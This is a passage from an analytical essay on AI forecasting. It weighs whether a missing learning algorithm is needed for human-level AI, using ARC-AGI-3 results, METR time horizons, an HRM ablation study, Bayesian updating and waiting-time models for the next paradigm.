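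Only part of the progress came from the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, so most of the rise to 62.7% came from a better model. In 2025 ARC Prize had put the slogan "New ideas still needed" on its website. Whether Astra contains a new idea depends on what counts as one and on facts that OpenAI has not disclosed.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicts the prediction that people would stay ahead in learning from little experience, at least in games of this kind. But the measure is narrow because it leaves out computation. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize had paid human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

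Byrnes can still reply that the games don't require building new concepts on top of one another. They draw only on basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and have a few fixed rules. ARC Prize similarly says that solving them does not prove AGI, because the real world is more complex and open-ended. The result is much harder to reconcile with the stronger view that models with fixed weights learn almost nothing in use, because Astra invented its own shorthand for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan many moves ahead.

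### Long work without help

People who think a learning algorithm is missing often say that AI does well on short tasks and badly on long ones, where a person would learn along the way. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, tests something close to this. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks and finds how its success falls as they get longer. The usual way to summarise the results is a curve such as

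$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the AI's chance of success at a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance falls. The time horizon, $h$, is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

Suppose that the horizon has reached 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a pace within the range of METR's estimates for the period since 2024. It would then take 6.2 more doublings, or about 22 months, to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. If known methods suffice, the horizon should grow to roughly that length, though not necessarily in that time. If models cannot accumulate understanding, growth should slow when the horizon is somewhere between a day and a year, and it should slow first on work that resembles nothing in the training data.

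An employer expects much more than success half the time. If $\beta$ is 1, an AI with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only at tasks of about 16 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR expects the trend at high reliability to be similar. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge all of their work than when a program checks it. The trend might therefore bend for messy work while continuing to rise for tasks that a program can check.

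The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Anyone predicting a time horizon should say which task set it refers to.

A deeper problem is that a long task need not be a novel one. An AI could do 2,000 hours of programming without encountering an idea that was missing from its training data. Byrnes's test of building a billion-dollar company unaided is better in this respect. No manual explains how to run a particular new business, and a founder has to learn for years from customers, rivals and mistakes.

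A success would refute his view, but one failure would be almost no evidence for it, since nearly all human founders fail to get that far. The test is also slow, and most forecasts of human-level AI would be out of date by the time an AI passed it. A smaller trial would be more useful. An investor could give 100 AI agents and 100 people the same modest sum to start a business and compare their profits after one year and after three. If the agents are missing something, their businesses might start well and then fall behind as the human founders learned. The organisers would have to decide beforehand which jobs, such as signing contracts, people could do for the agents.

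### Taking a brain-inspired model apart

Another test is possible when someone claims to have found part of the missing algorithm. In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). They said its design was inspired by how the brain processes information at several levels and speeds. It had only 27 million weights and learned from about 1,000 tasks, yet it reportedly solved 41% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the original coloured grids. Many people took this as a sign that a brain-like method could replace LLMs.

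HRM has two modules, a slow one that plans and a fast one that works out details. They take turns updating a shared set of numbers and then produce a draft answer. An outer loop feeds the result back in so that the model can improve it, and the model learns when to stop. To get more training data, Wang and colleagues rotated, flipped and recoloured each puzzle up to 1,000 times. At test time, the model also solved altered copies of each puzzle and gave the most common answer.

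ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first checked HRM's score. HRM solved 32% of puzzles that were not public, which was impressive for its size, and 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The researchers then ran ablations.

| Change | Effect on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Loses about 5 points at most |
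| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | Gains 13 points |
| Go from one pass to eight | Doubles the score |
| Train only on the puzzles used in the test, without about 560 others | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Comes within 4% of the best score |

The hierarchy, the brain-inspired part of HRM, contributed little. Even the 5 points may overstate its value, since HRM used more computation than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer for the job. Most of the success came from the outer loop and from training on altered copies of the example grids in the test puzzles. The model never saw the answers it had to give, so this training was not cheating. Both techniques already existed. The loop resembles the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that also passes its results through the same layers repeatedly.

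The system was also less general than one might think from its score. To solve a puzzle, HRM received a label and relied on what it had learned about that label in training, rather than reading the puzzle's examples. It could not solve a puzzle that had no label. A later model, the Tiny Recursive Model, replaced the two modules with a single small network but kept this limitation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that its score fell to zero when the label was blank or wrong. Voting among 1,000 attempts added nearly 11 points to its score, and the model reached most of its final accuracy at the first step of its loop.

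HRM is therefore weak evidence for a missing algorithm and almost none for the claim that neuroscience will supply it. Wang and colleagues had presented the hierarchy as the key. A defender could answer that the loops are brain-like too, since the cortex is full of feedback connections. But if any useful part can count as the brain-inspired one after the ablation, the ablation doesn't test whether inspiration from the brain helped. Anyone who announces a brain-inspired advance should say which component comes from the brain, then compare versions with and without it, using the same number of weights and the same amount of computation.

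### How far one result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's mind. Let $M$ be the view that an algorithm is missing, $K$ the view that known methods suffice, and $R$ a result. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid R)}{P(K \mid R)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(K)} \times \frac{P(R \mid M)}{P(R \mid K)}$$

The odds for one view over the other after a result equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the result is if the first view is true than if the second is.

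Suppose a forecaster gave $K$ and $M$ even odds in January 2026, and before the end of the year a model with fixed weights needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. The probabilities here are illustrative. The forecaster had given this result a 50% chance if $K$ was true. The forecaster's version of $M$ was strict: no model can learn an unfamiliar environment efficiently without changing its weights. Under $M$, the forecaster had therefore given the result only a 10% chance, to allow for the games proving too easy. The odds of $M$ to $K$ would become 0.1 to 0.5, or one to five, and the forecaster's belief in a missing algorithm would fall from 50% to 17%.

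A vague version of $M$ is only the claim that LLMs will never match people at something. Almost any score in a game is compatible with that claim, so the result might have a 45% chance if the claim is true. Observing the result then lowers belief in the claim only from 50% to 47%.

| Version of the missing-algorithm view | Chance it gave the result | Belief in it after the result | Belief if the result had not happened |
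|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10% | 17% | 64% |
| 60% sharp, 40% vague | 24% | 32% | 60% |
| Vague | 45% | 47% | 52% |

A vague claim is hard to disprove, but it also gains little support when results turn out in its favor. Someone who holds the precise version of the claim would have had good reason to become more confident if Astra had failed.

The middle row describes a forecaster who is unsure which version is right. The result lowers this person's confidence in the sharp version from 30% to 8% and raises their confidence in the vague one from 20% to 24%. Since the vague version is now the more likely of the two, they can reasonably restate their view, much as Byrnes did when he gave up the word "plateau". But their total confidence has fallen from 50% to 32%, and it would be dishonest to restate the view after bad news without also becoming less confident in it.

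A vague version of $K$ also makes the result shift belief less. If $K$ means only that known methods will eventually produce human-level AI, the result might have had a 20% chance under $K$. Belief in the sharp version of $M$ then falls to 33% instead of 17%.

The same calculation shows why we have learned so little from the historical models. A model as weak as TypewriterLM would fail to discover general relativity at least 99% of the time even if known methods suffice, and perhaps 99.9% of the time if an algorithm is missing. A failure therefore raises the probability that an algorithm is missing from 50% to 50.2%.

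### What to write down in advance

Such likelihoods are most useful when recorded beforehand, because they are easy to adjust once the result is known. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) is an example. Its author, who works at METR, recorded forecasts for the year on 14 January and judged within weeks that those for software engineering were much too conservative.

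A forecaster who wants to learn from the next few years of results should write down:

- which of the three claims is at stake (insufficiency, a single algorithm or neuroscience), and which test of human-level AI it refers to;
- which methods count as known today, and which of the four grades of novelty would count as a missing algorithm;
- what the system may use, including memory, tools, changes to its weights, human help and a maximum amount of computation;
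- the task, the passing score, the deadline and the judge, along with how the judge will check for leaked knowledge;
- the probability of a pass if known methods suffice, and the probability if they do not;
- the result that would cut the forecaster's confidence in their own view by half.

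## If something is missing, how long would it take to find?

A missing algorithm could be discovered next year, so its absence alone doesn't show that human-level AI is far off, though people often conclude that it does. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimated the wait from the age of earlier advances. When he wrote in May 2026, the transformer was nine years old, so he guessed that an equally revolutionary advance was about nine years away, with a 25% chance of arriving within three. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so he guessed that an advance of that size was about sixteen years away, with a 25% chance of arriving within five. He pointed out that people who believe in LLMs also expect to wait roughly three to five years.

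### The waiting-time rule

Alexander calls his rule Lindy's Law and states its results without deriving them. They follow from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next. Let $T$ be the length of the whole gap and $t$ the part that has already passed. If today is a random moment, the fraction $t/T$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within $s$ more years if the whole gap is no longer than $t+s$, so

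$$P(T \le t+s) = P\left(\frac{t}{T} \ge \frac{t}{t+s}\right) = 1 - \frac{t}{t+s} = \frac{s}{t+s}$$

The chance reaches one quarter at $s = t/3$, which is three years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning. It reaches one half at $s = t$ and rises slowly after that, reaching 90% only at $s = 9t$.

| When the clock starts | Years waited | 25% chance within | Even chance within | 90% chance within |
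|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Mountcastle's proposal about the cortex (1978) | 48 | 16 years | 48 years | 432 years |

The last row, which is not Alexander's, counts from when Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex performs one basic operation. Nobody has yet identified that operation. Which period is measured changes the answer far more than any refinement of the arithmetic. Someone who thinks any good replacement for the LLM would do can use the first row, but someone who thinks AI needs the cortex's own algorithm should probably use the last.

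The past rate of advances gives a less hopeful answer than Alexander's. His list contains three advances since the perceptron of 1958 that were at least as big as the transformer, including the transformer. If such advances arrive at random at a steady average of three in 68 years, the chance of one in the next three years is 12%. The list has two advances as big as deep learning, which makes the chance of another within 5.3 years about 15%. These chances may be too low, because the averages include decades when few people worked on neural networks.

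Alexander discusses the opposite worry, that the easy discoveries go first. He replies that fields usually gain researchers as discoveries get harder, and that the two effects roughly cancel. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, so he treats his figures as an upper bound on the wait. Measuring the wait in work instead of years shows how much this growth might matter. If research grows by 20% a year and does not get harder, the nine years since the transformer contain 4.4 years of work at today's rate, and the next three will contain 4.0. The chance of an advance in those three years is then $4.0/(4.4+4.0)$, or 47%. That is nearly twice Alexander's figure, but it depends on the new researchers looking for new paradigms, and most of them work on LLMs.

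The rule also assumes that people recognise an advance when it comes. In 2018 few could have said that the transformer, published the year before, was one. The next advance of that kind may already be in print, waiting for somebody to scale it up. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says that most of that time went on scaling, and that a laboratory could now give a promising new method enough computation almost at once.

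### Reasons to expect a long wait

One reader found Byrnes's essay reassuring. The reader argued that if LLMs stall, there is no strong reason to expect something much better within five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and still has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Byrnes himself says people have spent decades and billions of dollars on the search.

Benson-Tilsen gives a different reason. He thinks a strong mind depends on many ideas, which evolution found and we mostly lack. He doesn't think simulating evolution on computers would be an easy way to get them, because the shortcuts that make a simulation feasible may also remove whatever enabled real evolution to produce so many innovations. He also warns against assuming that a crude version of an idea has the power of the full one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improved by playing against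 itself. Children also learn through play, but their play has far more structure than a board game against a copy of oneself.

If he is right about the number of ideas, Alexander's rule is too optimistic, because it gives the wait for only one. Suppose each advance has the same chance of arriving in any year, and an even chance of arriving within nine years. The chance of one advance within three years is then 21%. If human-level AI needs two, and nobody can start on the second before finding the first, the chance of both within three years is about 2%, and it takes nearly 22 years, rather than nine, to reach an even chance. Extra researchers would also help less, since they can't work in parallel on steps that depend on one another. But nobody knows how many ideas are missing, and Benson-Tilsen allows that one more insight might be enough.

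### Reasons to expect a short one

Experiments that use about a human lifetime's worth of computation have become much cheaper. Another reader replied to Byrnes that a training run of $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is perhaps that amount, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* cites an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that $10^{24}$ operations cost about $10 million in 2019. At that price, the smaller run would have cost $3 million, so $10 million would have paid for three such runs in 2019 and fifty in 2025. The reader thought that, leaving LLMs aside, cheap computing and growing investment justified at most about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

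This argument is strongest for people who think the missing algorithm needs about as much computation as the brain. It is weaker for Byrnes, whose guess is about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. By Cotra's figure, that would have cost only $200,000 in 2019. If he is right, the price of computation has not been the obstacle for years, and lowering it further won't bring the discovery much closer.

Alexander also argues that if LLMs stopped improving, there would be a few months of confusion, and then laboratories would try the many proposals they already have until one worked. A stall would redirect a great deal of money and talent. But he offers no evidence that any of the existing proposals would work, and if an algorithm really is missing, it may not be among them.

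### Byrnes's two estimates

Byrnes expects a new paradigm, but not necessarily a long wait for it. In *Foom & Doom 1* he put superintelligence "probably 5 to 25 years" away, counting from 2025, while insisting that neither he nor anyone else knows. He answered people who thought five years too short by pointing out that modern language models didn't exist in 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023, even though companies had to build huge data centres and train many experts along the way. A cheaper method would avoid most of that. He reminded those who thought 25 years too long that hard problems can stay unsolved for decades. He doubted it would take less than five years because of his own impression of how far researchers had got.

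His other, much stranger estimate is that superintelligence will take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research once the new paradigm does anything that looks impressive. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. The AI 2027 scenario allows millions of person-years for the same progress. His two estimates are compatible because the first covers the whole search, including a long period in which the method looks like a curiosity, and the second covers only the research after it looks impressive.

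Byrnes expects nearly all the difficulty to come in the first stretch because he thinks a brain-like system would start with nothing and have to work its way up, as AlphaZero did. An LLM, by contrast, becomes useful early by imitating what people have written. By the time a brain-like system could do useful intellectual work, the hard part would be over, and researchers could then add neurons, speed it up and run many copies.

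Greenblatt's comment under the essay challenges the second estimate. He expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient, and to become useful first on huge clusters or in combination with LLMs. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computation to get from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's. Greenblatt seems right that engineers would combine a promising method with LLMs as soon as they could, since that would be the quickest way to profit from it. But a 300-fold increase is less of a barrier if the method needs little computation to begin with. A run of $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations could grow 300-fold and still use less computation than GPT-4's training did.

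If Byrnes is right, forecasters would have little warning. The method would look useless until about two years before superintelligence, so today's unimpressive brain-inspired systems would be little evidence that superintelligence is far off.

### Would someone have found it already?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is associated with the objection that if a much more powerful method existed, somebody would already have found it, because the profits would be enormous. Byrnes concedes that when so much money is at stake, sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rare. He lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

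Failing to find something should lower our confidence that it exists, but only slightly if the search was unlikely to succeed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a much better method is within reach, and that if it is, researchers had a 50% chance of finding it by now. Since they haven't found it, the probability that it is within reach falls to 33%. If they had only a 20% chance of finding it, because nearly all the money went to LLMs, the probability falls to 44%. The brain also gives us a reason to believe that an efficient method exists, and we have no similar reason to believe in most hypothetical inventions.

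Byrnes's main comparison was with the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. His explanation was "I dunno! I guess it's hard." He added that a proof might turn out to be elegant, and that even billions of dollars might not have produced one.

Now that Alpöge and Claude have proved it, the comparison supports him on the main point. In 2025 someone could have argued, wrongly, that mathematicians would already have found a proof if one were within reach. The proof fits less well with his hope of elegance, since it runs to millions of lines, though a shorter one may follow. Because Claude did a large part of the work, the proof counts most against another claim in the same essay, that LLMs will help to find the next paradigm only as PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and Google have helped researchers.

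The hypothesis also shows how the waiting-time rule can fail. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859, so in mid-2025 it had been open for 166 years, and the rule gave it less than a 1% chance of being resolved within eighteen months. The rule assumes that the years already spent are a fair guide to the years ahead, which can be wrong when a new kind of searcher arrives. The hypothesis is a clear example, but one case chosen because it was resolved cannot refute the rule.

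### AI joins the search

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

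If AI makes a search $k$ times as fast from now on, the next $s$ years count as $ks$ years, and the waiting-time rule becomes

$$P = \frac{ks}{t+ks} = \frac{s}{t/k + s}$$

If AI made the search 1.7 times as fast, the chance of another advance as big as deep learning would reach 25% in 3.1 years instead of 5.3. But METR measured progress at improving LLMs, mostly on tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes. We don't know whether AI speeds up the search for a different learning algorithm by the same factor. Byrnes would presumably put the factor close to 1. He says he would hardly care if he were wrong, because he worries about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

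A reader of his essay argued that LLMs would probably have to surpass human researchers before they could invent a better paradigm by themselves. In that case, known methods would have been enough for AI research, and the missing algorithm would matter only for the other things people can do.

### A forecast that mixes both views

A forecaster who doesn't know whether an algorithm is missing can work out a date for each possibility and combine them. Let $p$ be the probability that one is missing. The chance of human-level AI within $s$ years of the end of 2026 is then

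$$F(s) = (1-p)\left(1 - 2^{-s/h}\right) + p\,\frac{s-d}{t+s-d}$$

The first term covers the case in which known methods suffice. In that case, the chance of still waiting halves every $h$ years, so the odds of success within $h$ years are even. The second term applies the waiting-time rule to the missing algorithm and adds $d$ years to develop it, so the term is zero until $s$ exceeds $d$. For illustration, let $p$ be 40%, $h$ four years, $t$ sixteen years and $d$ two years.

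| By the end of | If known methods suffice | If an algorithm is missing | Mixed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 11% | 34% |
| 2035 | 79% | 30% | 60% |
| 2045 | 96% | 52% | 78% |

The common inference is partly right. If this forecaster learned that an algorithm was missing, the year by which they give human-level AI a 50% chance would move from 2033 to 2044. But they would still give it a 30% chance by 2035, which is too high to dismiss.

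The next table changes one input at a time, first to a more hopeful value and then to a less hopeful one. Before any changes, the forecast is a 50% chance within 6.6 years and a 90% chance within 50.

| Input changed | Even chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Even-odds wait if known methods suffice: 2 or 8 years | 4.1 or 10.6 years | 50 or 54 years |
| Probability that an algorithm is missing: 20% or 60% | 5.1 or 9.0 years | 23 or 82 years |
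| Years already waited for the advance: 9 or 48 | 5.8 or 8.2 years | 30 or 146 years |
| Years to develop it: 0 or 5 | 6.1 or 7.7 years | 48 or 53 years |

With these numbers, the median date for human-level AI depends most on how soon known methods would succeed if they can, and second on whether an algorithm is missing. The late end of the forecast depends almost entirely on whether an algorithm is missing and how long it would take to find, because by then known methods have nearly always succeeded if they are going to. Two people who disagree strongly about the missing algorithm can therefore give median dates only a few years apart, while disagreeing by decades about when human-level AI is nearly certain.

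The formula treats the two cases as separate, but they probably aren't. The faster LLMs improve at research, the sooner they might find whatever they lack. Doubling the search speed shortens the wait for a 50% chance from 6.6 to 5.7 years, and the wait for a 90% chance from 50 to about 28 years.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The group behind AI 2027 now expects all this to happen much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group's biggest single piece of evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress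 by a factor of 1.7.

They then extrapolated several trends. One was research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Extending the recent rate in a straight line gave a date between July and September 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure, gave February 2027.

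None of these methods has a separate step for discovering a missing algorithm. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains why. Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods but took two seriously, those about continual learning and data efficiency. He would not have been very surprised if progress on them so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he doubted that AI research needed either of them, since companies could pool what their agents learned and retrain often. He expected new paradigms to follow soon after automated research had become much faster. He left open whether the model should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm would change the trend.

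The forecast therefore depends on research taste continuing to improve without the missing algorithm. If Byrnes is right that LLMs cannot build new concepts on top of one another, this improvement should level off before LLMs match the best human researchers, and the automated search would never properly start. It has not leveled off so far, but Lifland and colleagues are extrapolating from ordinary researchers to the best ones, and Byrnes would expect it to level off in that range.

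The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred in November. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in their original scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The group deserves credit for publishing such checks, but a forecast that can move this far in three months could move back.

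In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the group has gone slightly too far. He gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one appeared by the end of 2028. He reports that Patel, who had argued that models lacked continual learning, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The illustrative mixed forecast gives human-level AI only about a 10% chance by the end of 2027. To reach even 35% while keeping the 40% probability that an algorithm is missing, the forecaster would need a 58% chance of success within a year if known methods suffice. Raising that chance further could not bring the forecast to 65%, because the forecaster sees only a 60% chance that known methods suffice. Anyone who gives 65% must either think a missing algorithm is less likely than this forecaster does, or expect AI to find and develop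 it within about a year.
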